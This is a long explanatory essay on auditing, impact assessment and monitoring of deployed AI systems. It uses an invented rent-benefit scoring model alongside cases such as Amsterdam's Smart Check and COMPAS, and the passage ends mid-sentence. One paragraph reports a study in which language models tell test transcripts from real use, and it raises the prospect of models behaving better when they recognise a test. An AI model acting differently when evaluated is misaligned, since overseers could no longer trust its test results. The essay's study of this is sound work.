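# Checking AI systems in use against ethical principles: audits, impact assessments and why they are scarce

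## What audits, impact assessments and monitoring are

Organisations use AI systems to screen job applicants, assess loan applications and select welfare claims for investigation. Many of them have also adopted ethical principles, which are general commitments such as fairness, privacy or accountability that their systems should meet. Three kinds of work can show whether a system meets them once its decisions affect people. An impact assessment is a structured account of whom a system may affect, how, and what someone will do about it. An audit is a structured examination of a specific system against stated claims or criteria that ends in documented findings. Post-deployment monitoring is repeated or continuous measurement of a system after it enters real use.

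Many of the principles date back to guidelines from the late 2010s. In 2019, for example, an expert group of the European Commission published seven requirements for trustworthy AI. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) points out that the group already gave auditing a key role in accountability. Practice has lagged, and *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), a survey of people in and around the audit trade, describes such principles as fairly common and hard to apply.

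### A benefit office and its promise

An invented case helps show how the three activities differ. A city's benefit office receives a thousand applications a month for help with rent. It uses a model bought from a software company to score each application for how likely it is to be complete and correct. The company is the provider, the organisation that builds or supplies the system, and the office is the deployer, the organisation that uses it on people. The office ranks the month's applications by score and pays the top 600 within a week. The other 400 go to caseworkers, who may ask for bank statements and need about six weeks. A caseworker can overrule the ranking, and only a caseworker can refuse a claim. The city promises on its website that its use of the model is fair, transparent and accountable.

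Nobody can yet say what would count as breaking that promise. Suppose some applicants are subtenants without a written lease. The form has a field for the lease, and leaving it empty lowers the score, so these applicants tend to be among the 400.

Staff carrying out an impact assessment start with the people the system could affect. Before launch, they would list who applies and who could lose by the ranking, and a tenants' association might tell them about the subtenants. They would write down the harm (six weeks without rent money, perhaps an eviction), a way to measure it, and the name of the official who must put it right. *Assembling Accountability* (2023), a study by the research institute Data & Society of impact assessments in fields from the environment to privacy, treats this link between what a system does and who should remedy its problems as the core of the method. The study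 also separates impacts from harms. If a hiring algorithm makes more errors about women than about men, the error rates are the measurable impact, and the unfair exclusion from a job is the harm. Assessors should identify the harm first, because a team that starts with whatever is easy to measure may never get to it. A system can also do harm while working exactly as specified. The office's model might predict missing paperwork perfectly and still leave subtenants without rent money, which its accuracy figures would not show.

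*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes an audit as a comparison of a product's real behaviour with clearly stated expectations, and an impact assessment as a more open-ended inquiry that includes the trade-offs behind using the system. At the benefit office, an auditor would first have to turn "fair" into something testable, such as that subtenants with valid claims reach the fast track as often as leaseholders with valid claims. The auditor would then take a few months of real applications, have caseworkers establish which claims were valid, and compare how often valid claims from each group reached the fast track.

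People use the word "audit" for checks that differ widely in scope. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Examining the Black Box* (2020) distinguishes bias audits from regulatory inspections. A bias audit is a narrow test of one hypothesis, modelled on experiments in which researchers send out identical job applications under different names. A regulatory inspection is a broad examination of staff behaviour and office procedure as well as code and data. A city announcing that its model "passed an audit" could mean either. If it means a bias audit that found no difference between men and women, the audit did not test for any other kind of discrimination.

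*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) counts any measurement of a system as monitoring, continuous or not, once the system is at least partly in real operation. Each month the office could record what share of subtenants reached the fast track, how often caseworkers overruled the ranking, how many applicants complained, and which version of the model was running. A jump in one of these numbers would not prove the model unfair, but the office would know where to look.

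| Activity | Question at the benefit office | When | Document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impact assessment | Who may lose by the ranking, how badly, and who will put it right? | Before launch, and again when the model, the benefit rules or the applicants change | An account of affected groups, harms, countermeasures and responsible officials |
| Audit | Do subtenants with valid claims reach the fast track as often as leaseholders with valid claims? | At set dates after launch, or after a serious complaint | A report with criteria, data, method and findings |
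| Post-deployment monitoring | Has anything moved since the last audit? | Every month while the office uses the model | A log of measurements, alert levels and the action that staff took |

The Ada Lovelace Institute found that people use "impact assessment" to mean both a forecast of risks before launch and a study of effects afterwards. Its example of the second kind is a 2018 evaluation in which Stanford researchers compared outcomes for children before and after a child-welfare office in Pennsylvania began using a risk score. According to ISO (2025), the international standard on impact assessments, ISO/IEC 42005, covers a system's whole life cycle. IEC (2025), which co-published the standard, says it is for organisations that use AI, such as a benefit office, as well as those that build it.

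### Who does the checking, and what they get to see

*Who Audits the Auditors?* sorts audits by the auditor's relationship to the organisation being audited. In a first-party audit, the organisation audits itself. In a second-party audit, it hires a contractor to do so. In a third-party audit, the auditor is an outsider who has no contract with it.

Internal auditors normally see the most because they can have white-box access, meaning they can inspect the model, its data and its code. They are also well placed to get faults fixed. In 2018, the press reported that Amazon had abandoned a hiring algorithm after an internal review found that it discriminated against women. Such news is rare because companies seldom publish their internal audits or say whether they acted on them.

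Contractors see what the client agrees to show them, and the client may also control what the public learns. When HireVue, a candidate-screening company, hired the consultancy ORCAA, the consultants read documentation and interviewed people inside and outside the company. Critics then accused HireVue of misrepresenting the results and of requiring readers of the report to sign a non-disclosure agreement.

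Outsiders usually have black-box access, meaning they see only a system's inputs and outputs, but they answer to nobody at the company. Journalists at ProPublica, working from outside, showed that a score sold to American courts for predicting reoffending falsely flagged Black defendants more often than white ones. Even black-box access is hard to get at a benefit office, because a researcher can't realistically file a thousand invented rent claims the way they could run a thousand photographs through a commercial face-recognition service.

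Sources disagree about what counts as an audit and how to classify one. By the convention that Raji and colleagues report, a second party is the other side of a contract, such as a public body that checks a product it is buying, and investigations by journalists and academics do not count as audits. *Pragmatic auditing* (2024) also classes a separate team within the same organisation as a second party. So if the city's own data team examines the purchased model, one reader will call the result a first-party audit and another a second-party audit. In *Auditing AI Behavior*, Diakopoulos (2026) would call a product team's check of its own product an "evaluation" or "assurance" exercise rather than an audit. When judging an audit, the label matters less than who chose the auditor, who paid, what the auditor could see and who decided whether to publish.

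A purchased model is harder to audit because the evidence is split between two organisations. The software company holds the code and training data but has no contact with applicants. The office holds the applications, caseworkers' decisions and complaints, and may have no right to inspect the model. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, conclude that no single actor sees the whole of a complex system. An auditor of the rent model would need cooperation from both the company and the office.

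### Why a test before release is not enough

The software company will have tested its model before selling it, and the office may ask why that is not enough. Amsterdam's experience with a system close to the invented one offers an instructive answer. The city built a model called Smart Check to pick out welfare applications that deserved investigation. It prepared carefully. The Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry, the official public description, lists a data-protection assessment, a human-rights assessment and staff training against automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. According to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, the city also consulted a council of welfare recipients, who sharply criticised the project.

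Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, obtained the test results for Amsterdam's welfare fraud model and published them in *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. In a trial without consequences for applicants, the first version wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one. The city reweighted the training data, and the gap nearly vanished. In 2023, the city used the model to screen all incoming applications for a few months. During that period, the model wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men. It also reversed the original nationality bias, wrongly flagging Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. The number of investigations mostly rose, and they were hardly more likely than before to find a real problem. The city shelved the project in November 2023.

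It is still unclear why the bias changed direction. More than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation-worthy", while the city's caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of beneficiaries. Lighthouse Reports thinks the model flagged too many people because its threshold was set too low, but that does not explain the reversal. One short pilot also cannot show how often such surprises happen. But Amsterdam had tested more thoroughly than most buyers of software will, and it learned of the new biases only because it kept measuring after launch.

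The general causes that Vadlamani and colleagues name include shifting data, users who adapt to the system, and unintended uses. All three could arise at the benefit office. If a factory closes, half of next month's applicants may never have claimed before, unlike the people in the company's test data. If word gets round that a scanned lease speeds up payment, applicants may start attaching any document that looks like one, and a high score will no longer mean what it did. A manager short of staff may begin to use low scores to decide whom to visit at home. The company did not test for any of these changes, and could not have tested for all of them.

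Testing the model measures how accurate its scores are, but the decision that affects applicants is the one a caseworker makes after seeing the score. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) works through a hypothetical scenario for Avola, a decision-support tool for benefit caseworkers. Staff miss a technical error because they regard the tool as a neutral application of the law, and they deny benefits to someone who is eligible. Human involvement can also improve outcomes. *Better Together?* (2025) reports a field experiment in child protection with 4,681 participants, in which teams deciding whom to investigate could consult a risk score for a random selection of families. When the score was available, disparities in harm to children by race, ethnicity, gender and income roughly halved. Examining the algorithm alone would not have revealed either outcome, so the office has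 to measure what its own caseworkers do with the ranking.

Suppliers also change their products. In the Gender Shades audit, researchers tested three commercial face-analysis services and found the most errors for darker-skinned women. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute, when researchers repeated the test a year later, all three companies had released new versions, and error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by between 17.7% and 30.4%. The audit may well have prompted these improvements, but its figures no longer described the products customers were using, and an update can also make a product worse. If the rent model's supplier installs a new version, the office's last audit report describes a model it no longer uses.

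A further problem is that some language models can tell a test from real use. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, showed 12 models a mixture of transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked them which were which. They scored each model by the chance that it ranked a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing would score 0.5. The models scored 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model in each commercial family did best. The models were asked to make this distinction, and the experiment did not measure whether they behave better when they recognise a test. If a model did, its test results would not predict its behaviour in real use. OpenAI similarly cautions in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings", and that readers should weigh it together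 with the findings on evaluation awareness. A simple scoring model like the benefit office's cannot recognise a test, but a chatbot that advised applicants on their claims might be able to.

### The order of the work

A full check runs through five steps: specify, assess, audit, monitor, respond. The order matters because each step needs something from the one before.

Specifying means turning a principle into criteria that a system can fail. When ProPublica published its finding on the reoffending score, the developer replied that the score met another definition of fairness, under which a given score should mean the same risk for every group. Both sides could support their claims from the same data, as Vadlamani and colleagues describe, because they had never agreed on the criterion. The benefit office can avoid this dispute by choosing and justifying a definition of fairness before anyone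 measures the system's results.

The impact assessment then determines which groups and harms to measure. Without it, the auditor at the benefit office would probably compare men with women and overlook subtenants. The audit provides the first careful measurements of the live system, and monitoring repeats the easier ones and compares the results with the audit's. When the office adopts a new model version or a benefit rule changes, it revisits the impact assessment.

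Responding is a separate step because someone has to act on the findings. Diakopoulos argues that audits produce information which others must understand and apply, and that they may choose not to. Facebook commissioned a human rights impact assessment of its systems in Myanmar and then, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute, acted against the recommendations. Amsterdam did respond, by stopping its use of Smart Check. The English version of its register entry, last changed in September 2025, lists the system as out of use but still includes the finding from before the pilot that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics. Before the benefit office ranks its first application, someone there needs the authority to suspend the ranking and the duty to reopen wrongly delayed claims and correct what the city has told the public.

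## How large the shortage is

Anyone who does this work for the benefit office will want methods already tried on a live system. Researchers have searched for such methods several times since 2019 and found few. Others have counted published audits or searched records of AI failures for signs of monitoring. None of them measured the share of deployed systems that anyone checks. That would require a full list of the systems in use, and existing inventories are incomplete.

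### Tools for running a system, and whether they work

*From What to How* (Morley, Floridi and colleagues, 2019), an early review of 425 sources, found plenty of tools for building a model but very few for running one. It sorted the tools into a grid by five ethical principles and seven stages of a system's life. The fullest part of the grid held methods for explaining a model's output during testing, while the deployment column was "very sparsely populated". Most of the tools, whatever their stage, came with little help on how to use them. The review left out tools made for a single industry and could not cover those that companies kept to themselves, so hospitals or banks may have had more tools than the grid suggests.

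Six years later, Kuehnert, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance*, ran a new search for tools, meaning practical instruments such as questionnaires, software or documentation templates, rather than statements of principles. They took the top 100 results from two academic search engines for each of a long list of phrases, such as "responsible AI" and "AI risk management", added the tools in five earlier reviews, and ended up with 226 tools. For each one they recorded which stages of a system's life it addresses, whose work it supports, and whether its own documentation mentions any test of how usable or effective it is.

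The documentation of 82 of the 226 tools (36.3%) mentioned such a test. (The paper lists 151 untested tools, but 226 minus 82 is 144, which also fits its percentages.) Of those 82, 59.8% address statistical modelling, 26.8% (22 tools) address monitoring and 23.2% (19 tools) address deployment, the step of fitting a model into a larger decision process. Some tools address both monitoring and deployment.

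The benefit office would find even fewer tools meant for its caseworkers or the subtenants. Of the 82 tools, nine address people who work with a system's output, and eight address the communities it affects. Only two tools cover every stage from the first idea to monitoring: the US Government Accountability Office's Accountability Framework, a set of questions and procedures for auditors, and Microsoft's AI Fairness Checklist.

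The 36.3% could be too high or too low. Kuehnert and colleagues accepted a hypothetical case study as validation. Model Cards, a well-known template for summarising a model's purpose and performance, counted as validated because it had two such examples, and later research found that its emphasis on accuracy leads people to overlook other harms. But they counted a tool as unvalidated if outside researchers tested it after publication and its makers never updated the documentation.

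In *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools*, Berman, Goyal and Madaio (2024) review 37 publications that discuss evaluations of 27 tools. They distinguish usability, or how easily people can work with a tool, from effectiveness, or whether using the tool causes the result it exists to produce. If the benefit office adopted a fairness checklist, a usability test would check whether staff understand the questions and can answer them in an afternoon. An effectiveness test would check whether subtenants with valid claims get their money sooner at offices that use the checklist than at similar offices that don't. Most of the publications deal with usability, and only four discuss effectiveness directly. Two of those four tried out workshop guides, one in a classroom and one in a series of pilot workshops.

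In many of the studies, one person works alone with a tool and a public dataset, such as an extract from the 1994 US census. An analyst at the benefit office who found a gap between subtenants and leaseholders would still have to persuade a manager to act on it, and these studies can't show whether the tool helps with that.

Berman and colleagues picked the 27 tools for variety, so four publications in 37 can't be taken as the rate for the whole field. Like the larger reviews, their sample has more tools for testing (nine) than for deployment (four) or monitoring (three). Berman and colleagues also point out that the US Department of Education runs a clearinghouse that assesses the evidence on new curricula and other teaching interventions. They knew of no central collection of evaluations for AI ethics tools, so a buyer has to look for the evidence one tool at a time.

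### What practitioners say they lack

A literature search misses methods that people use but never write up, so it helps to ask the people who do the monitoring. Rao and colleagues did so for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which published the results in March 2026 as NIST AI 800-4. They held three online workshops in April and May 2025: one with 33 experts from federal agencies, one with 26 from universities, companies and civil society, and one with 157 participants from NIST's AI Consortium. They put the total at over 250, but these figures add up to 216. They also reviewed 87 papers, and two reviewers then sorted passages from the papers and the participants' statements into six categories of monitoring.

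| Category | Question | What the benefit office might track |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Whether high-scoring applications still turn out to be complete and correct |
| Operations | Is the service reliable? | Days on which scores arrived late or not at all |
| Human factors | How do people work with the system, and can they understand it? | How often caseworkers overrule the ranking, and why |
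| Security | Can someone attack or misuse it? | Uploads that seem designed to trick the model into a high score |
| Compliance | Does it follow the law and other rules? | Refusals that no caseworker decided |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it do people good more widely? | Evictions among people whose claims took the slow route |

Participants said they had no standards to judge their monitoring by, and they were often unsure which quantities to track. They also did not know where to find vetted outside tools, and one asked about the commercial products, "Has anyone assessed them?" Others asked how far a number may move before somebody must step in, and what that person should then do.

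The difficulties vary by category. For functionality, people seemed more worried about how to measure it well than about what to measure, while for compliance they seemed more worried about what to measure. Human factors took up a larger share of the workshop statements than of the literature, which Rao and colleagues say may mean that researchers have neglected the subject. That would be a problem for the benefit office, where so much depends on the caseworkers.

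Some of this shortage may never go away. Rao and colleagues list as a separate barrier the fact that monitoring depends on the particular use. A rent office vitally needs to know the share of subtenants on the fast track, but that measurement would be meaningless in a hospital. A standard could cover how both should choose a measurement, how often to take it and how to record it, but it could hardly give them the same list of measurements.

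The workshops gathered the opinions of roughly two hundred experts and focused on generative AI such as chatbots. Participants also complained of high costs and weak incentives. Their comments are good evidence that people close to the work know of no accepted standard, but not of how many organisations monitor their systems, which nobody at the workshops tried to count.

### How few audits anyone can read

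Almost no audits of AI systems have been published in much of the world. In *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026) looked for audits and assessments, by contractors or outsiders, of systems deployed in Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia. They found fewer than twenty published in the past decade, or roughly ten to fifteen by their strictest definition. They found no fully published audit for sub-Saharan Africa, Southeast Asia or the Caribbean. By comparison, Latin America alone has 234 documented public-sector algorithms, many of them in welfare, health, education, justice and policing.

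The cases they found include an audit of Robot Laura, a system that warns Brazilian hospitals when a patient is likely to deteriorate. In Argentina, university researchers reconstructed a model that predicted teenage pregnancies in Salta, and a court ordered technical examinations of the facial recognition system that Buenos Aires used to find fugitives. Three Indian studies tested commercial face and speech recognition services. Amnesty International tried to audit a system that matches people's records across databases in the Indian state of Telangana, but could not get access, so it published its method and its human rights findings instead.

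The 234 algorithms come from one region and the fewer than twenty audits from five, so coverage is even thinner than these numbers suggest. But the researchers who compiled the inventory often could not tell whether an algorithm was still in use, and some may never have affected anyone. The number of audits also depends on what counts as one case. GobLab, a laboratory at a Chilean university, has assessed more than a dozen public-sector models and published short summaries. Counting each model separately would push the total past twenty.

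Galdon Clavell and Magaard also have a stake. They write for Eticas, an audit organisation that did much of the work included in the count and would benefit if funders began to require independent audits, as the paper recommends. That is no reason to dismiss the count, since a reader who knows of a missing audit can easily correct it. A team in another region or working in other languages might well find a few more.

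Part of the shortage is a failure to publish. Eticas completed two further audits in Latin America, one of a child-welfare risk model and one of a system that matches job seekers with vacancies, but neither report was published. The count of published audits is therefore a better measure of how much the public can read than of how often systems are audited. It also doesn't show how much better richer countries do, because Galdon Clavell and Magaard compare the Global South's published audits with the number of British firms that sell auditing services, which doesn't show how many audits those firms have done.

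### What records of failures can show

If few organisations monitor their systems, outsiders should usually be the ones who notice failures. Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026) examined this in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, using the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on AI failures. From its 1,365 records, they excluded deliberate misuse, scams, copyright disputes and anything from before 2020, which left 480 incidents. They then used automated text analysis to search the reports and the database's own fields for signs that the organisations involved had done what European law and a voluntary NIST framework call for after launch.

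The study found no evidence of post-market monitoring, which the EU's AI Act requires of providers of high-risk systems, in 77.1% of the incidents. Organisations' own monitoring revealed only 24 incidents (5.0%), while journalists, users, researchers, regulators and lawsuits revealed the other 456.

The 77.1% figure depends heavily on what reporters chose to write down. Suppose a newspaper reports how long the benefit office's subtenants wait for their rent money. The office may have logged the problem every month, but unless the article mentions the log, a keyword search will find no sign of monitoring. Actions that the public can see turn up much more often under the same method. Some recall, suspension or removal of the system appears in 57.5% of the incidents, and a reporter would be unlikely to leave that out.

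Mumtaz and colleagues also treat missing evidence inconsistently. They class 92.2% of the relevant incidents as having insufficient evidence under the EU's data protection law, but count the absence of any evidence of monitoring as non-compliance under the AI Act. If they had treated both laws the same way, the headline figure might have been much lower. They have not yet compared the automated coding with expert judgement, which they leave to future research.

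Although the EU adopted the AI Act in June 2024, its monitoring duty for high-risk systems did not yet bind anyone when the study appeared in May 2026. The organisations in the sample may have behaved badly, but they could not have broken that rule, so "non-compliance" is the wrong word in any case.

The study's most striking comparison is partly circular. Of the 24 incidents that organisations detected themselves, 87.5% count as fully or partly compliant with the monitoring duty, against 5.3% of the rest. Mumtaz and colleagues conclude that internal monitoring is at least a strong indicator of better compliance. But they judged whether an organisation was monitoring by keywords in the reports and by how the incident came to light, so an organisation whose monitoring caught the fault counts as monitoring almost by definition. On the NIST framework, where monitoring is only one of five items,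 the gap shrinks to 95.8% against 58.1%. Some real difference may remain, but we can't tell from these figures how large it is, because there are only 24 self-detected cases and better-run organisations are probably more likely to monitor.

Mumtaz and colleagues acknowledge a separate weakness in the 5.0% figure. An organisation that finds a fault and quietly fixes it will rarely end up in a public database, so we can't tell from this sample how often organisations catch their own failures. The sample does show that when an AI failure becomes public, someone outside the organisation has nearly always found it.

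### What is easy to find

Offices can choose from many monitoring tools, in what Rao and colleagues describe as a fast-growing market of commercial and open-source products. Engineers had long monitored ordinary software before they extended the practice to machine learning as MLOps, the automated testing, updating and monitoring of models in use. Rao and colleagues caution that these established tools cover only a small part of what more advanced AI systems need. A scoring model like the benefit office's is closer to what the tools were made for.

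Britain also has many firms that will check an AI system for a fee. A 2024 UK government study, which Galdon Clavell and Magaard cite, counted 524 firms that supply AI assurance, a broad term for goods and services that help establish whether an AI system can be trusted. Together they employed more than 12,500 people, but only 84 of the firms specialised in AI assurance. The number of suppliers also does not show how many live systems they examined or whether anyone outside saw the results. Some assurance does not involve examining a particular system. A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI, covers an organisation's processes and documentation, not what its model does to applicants. Practitioners may also have less experience than the number of firms suggests. In the 2022 survey *Who Audits the Auditors?*, only 37% of self-described practitioners had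 ever taken part in an audit.

Useful methods also exist under other names. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems from the Point of View of AI Ethics* (Kemell, Nurminen and Vakkuri) argues that much relevant research is "simply framed differently". It lists measurements that engineers already know, including statistical tests for changes in the incoming data, differences in outcomes between groups, user feedback, and how often a team has to withdraw a new version of a model. It finds that existing measurements can support several of the European expert group's seven requirements, including robustness, fairness and human oversight. For example, a test for changes in the data could show the benefit office that its applicants no longer resemble the people in the supplier's test data.

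The tool reviews would have missed much of this. Kuehnert and colleagues searched for phrases such as "responsible AI" and "AI governance", kept only tools designed for responsible AI, and dropped those they considered too narrow. They would probably have excluded a general-purpose program for detecting changes in data. Their count of 22 validated monitoring tools therefore covers only tools labelled as responsible AI, and the number of methods that could be used for monitoring must be higher.

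It is hard to say how much higher, because Kemell and colleagues offer a conceptual paper, not a trial. They show that there are things to measure, but accept that effects on society are difficult to capture in a metric, that early design decisions may leave nothing to monitor, and that choosing between measures of fairness is itself an ethical decision. They leave to future research which measurements should set off an alarm, and at what level. Participants in the NIST workshops asked much the same question.

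So evidence and agreement are scarcer than software or people to hire. The benefit office could buy a monitoring product and, in Britain at least, find a firm to examine its model. It would struggle to find good evidence that any method makes decisions fairer, or an accepted standard for how far the subtenants' share of fast payments may fall before someone must act. An office in Nairobi or Manila would probably also find no published audit from its region to compare with its own. The case for a shortage is strongest on effectiveness, because Berman and colleagues checked what the evaluations tested. There is still no proper count of how many organisations monitor their systems at all, so the case is weakest there, though the 480 incidents are suggestive.

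## Turning an ethical principle into a test

The benefit office has to write its own criteria because there is no accepted standard, and published guidelines will help only partly. In *Model Cards Revisited*, Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej (2025) reviewed 26 guidelines on ethics and AI, along with other material, and derived 43 requirements for the documentation that developers publish with a model. They grouped the requirements under twelve principles, each with its own question. For accuracy, the question is how developers ensure continuously correct output, and one of the requirements is to explain the mechanisms that keep the model accurate. This is more definite than "be reliable", but a supplier could meet it by describing any mechanism, because the requirement doesn't specify how accurate the model has to be.

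A criterion that a system can fail needs a claim, the people it covers, a quantity to measure, a threshold, a data source and a person who must act on the result. The table lists these for the benefit office, for both fairness and contestability, which is people's ability to challenge a decision and have it corrected. The office and the thresholds are invented.

| | Fairness | Contestability |
|---|---|---|
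| Claim | Subtenants with valid claims reach the fast track as often as leaseholders with valid claims | Anyone on the slow route can get a person to reconsider the ranking in time to matter |
| People covered | Everyone who applied in the past six months, including those who gave up | Everyone on the slow route, including those who never complained |
| Quantity | Share of each group's valid claims that went down the slow route | Working days from request to human review; share of requests upheld; share of applicants who knew they could ask |
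| Threshold | A gap of at most five percentage points | Nine in ten reviews within five working days; eight in ten applicants knew |
| Data source | Caseworkers' findings on a random sample of claims from both routes | The office's case log and a short telephone survey |
| Person who must act | The head of the benefit office | The head of appeals |

### Filling in the fairness column

The test needs data that the office doesn't have. An empty lease field doesn't identify subletters, because leaseholders who forget to attach a scan also leave it empty, so the form needs a question about subletting. The office also doesn't know which fast-track claims were valid, because it pays them without a caseworker's check. Caseworkers would have to check a random sample from both routes, preferably without seeing the scores, which might sway them.

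The result still depends on the caseworkers' judgement. Amsterdam admitted to Lighthouse Reports that the labelling of past cases for its welfare model was open to subjective interpretation. An easy precaution is to have two caseworkers judge some of the same claims and to report how often they disagree.

No statistical rule sets the limit at five points. American hiring has a rule of thumb, the four-fifths rule, but rent claims have no equivalent. The office could instead compare the ranking with caseworkers' earlier decisions. Amsterdam made this kind of comparison. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the city's caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, while the first version of the model was more likely to wrongly flag men and non-Dutch applicants. Such a comparison shows whether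 a system improves on the old process, but that process may have been poor, so the comparison is more useful alongside a fixed limit than in place of one.

The sample also has to be large enough to test the limit. If it contains 300 valid claims from subtenants and 420 from leaseholders, chance alone could easily move the measured gap by six points, so the office could not enforce a five-point limit with confidence.

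### Filling in the contestability column

Contestability is hard to count, but it leaves evidence that auditors can check. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, say auditors should verify that people can obtain the relevant information, challenge the data and the classification, reach a responsible human decision-maker and receive a timely remedy. The benefit office's case log can supply the dates when applicants asked for a review and when caseworkers gave one. The delay between them matters because a review in the fifth week of a six-week wait is nearly worthless.

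The share of requests upheld is much harder to interpret. Suppose 12 of a month's 400 slow-route applicants ask for a review, and caseworkers uphold nine of the requests. The caseworkers may be open-minded, or the ranking may make a lot of mistakes. If they upheld only one, the ranking might be mostly right, or the caseworkers might be accepting it without checking properly. Neither figure covers the 388 people who never asked, some of whom may not have known they could.

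The table therefore sets no pass mark for the share of requests upheld. The office should still record that share, and have a second caseworker re-examine a sample of the rejected requests and of the cases in which nobody complained. That would show whether the reviews catch the mistakes they should.

Applicants could still reject a system that passes the test. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* describes a study of benefit recipients in which a hypothetical right of appeal raised trust in AI only slightly, and those affected still fundamentally rejected it.

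### How the choice of measure decides the verdict

The dispute over COMPAS, the reoffending score that the company Northpointe sold to American courts, was almost entirely about which quantity to measure. COMPAS rates defendants from 1 to 10. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* compared scores from Broward County, Florida, with public records of new arrests within two years. The county used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial. The analysis counted any score of 5 or more as a prediction of reoffending.

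Among defendants with no new arrest, 45% of the Black defendants had received such a score, against 23% of the white ones. The opposite mistake, a low score followed by a new arrest, affected 28% of Black reoffenders and 48% of white reoffenders. When ProPublica raised the cut-off, which some critics thought too low, and counted only scores of 8 or more, Black defendants were three times as likely as white defendants to receive a false high-risk rating.

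Northpointe measured the share of defendants with higher scores who went on to reoffend, and found it roughly equal for Black and white defendants. ProPublica's own tables show similar shares, 63% for Black defendants and 59% for white ones. In its response, ProPublica agreed that the score was about equally predictive for both groups, but stood by its finding that the errors were distributed unequally between them.

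Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the score could not have satisfied both sides. Her argument rests on an identity that holds for any yes-or-no prediction about any group:

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

- **p** is the base rate, the share of the group for whom the predicted event really happens.
- **PPV**, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people for whom the event happens.
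- **FNR**, the false negative rate, is the share of people the system fails to flag among those for whom the event happens.
- **FPR**, the false positive rate, is the share of people the system flags among those for whom the event does not happen.

For example, suppose a sample contains 600 subtenants and 600 leaseholders, and 50% of the subtenants' claims and 30% of the leaseholders' claims are invalid. The event is now an invalid claim, and flagged claims go to the slow route. In both groups, 60% of the claims on the slow route are invalid (PPV = 0.6), and 30% of the invalid claims go to the fast track (FNR = 0.3).

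The subtenants then have 300 invalid claims, and the ranking sends 210 of them to the slow route. Those 210 make up 60% of the subtenants' claims on that route, so the total is 350, including 140 of their 300 valid claims, or 47%. The leaseholders have 180 invalid claims, and the ranking sends 126 of them to the slow route. Those 126 also make up 60% of the leaseholders' claims there, so the total is 210, including 84 of their 420 valid claims, or 20%.

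The software company could truthfully say that a claim on the slow route is equally likely to be invalid whichever group it comes from. But a subtenant with a valid claim would still be more than twice as likely as a leaseholder to wait six weeks, so the office would fail its own test by a wide margin.

Adjusting the cut-off would replace one gap with another. The office could send fewer subtenants down the slow route until it held only 20% of their valid claims, but it would then miss more of their invalid claims. If it missed half, the identity gives a PPV of 71% for subtenants, against 60% for leaseholders, so the two groups would now differ on the company's measure. The conflict disappears only if the base rates are equal or the ranking never flags a valid claim. In the Broward County data, the base rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants.

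Amsterdam faced the same conflict with Smart Check. For the first version of the model, Lighthouse Reports calculated four measures comparing applicants with and without Dutch nationality.

| Measure | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of the whole group | 53.0% | 34.6% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 17.7% | 13.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who did not merit investigation (FPR) | 43.9% | 25.9% |
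| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged (1 − PPV) | 33.3% | 39.6% |

Non-Dutch applicants do worse on the first three measures and Dutch applicants on the last. The size of the gap also varies among the first three. The city chose to measure the share of everyone in a group whom the model wrongly flagged. Non-Dutch applicants did about 30% worse on that measure and about 70% worse on the false positive rate.

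The city made this choice because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It thought the share of flags that were wrong reflected the model's efficiency more than its effect on vulnerable groups. But when it reweighted the training data to close the gap it cared about, the gap in that share grew substantially. The model had already wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other applicants, and that gap also widened.

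The best guide to choosing a measure is probably what happens to the people a system flags. Chouldechova examines cases in which a high score brings a stricter penalty, so a higher false positive rate in one group means harsher treatment of people who would not have reoffended. Similarly, a wrong flag at the benefit office costs someone with a valid claim six weeks of rent money, which is a good argument for using the false positive rate there. When a flag brings help, the main concern is the people the system misses.

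### Predicting the wrong thing

All these measures depend on the assumption that the system predicts the right event. That is doubtful for COMPAS, because an arrest is not the same as an offence, and a group that the police watch more closely will have more arrests for the same behaviour. Arrests are a proxy target, a measurable quantity used in place of the one that matters.

A system that predicts a proxy can do great harm even when it passes its own tests. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied a commercial score that American health systems use to choose patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. They had data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from one large hospital. The score predicted the cost of each patient's care, and it did so fairly, since Black and white patients with the same score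 went on to cost roughly the same.

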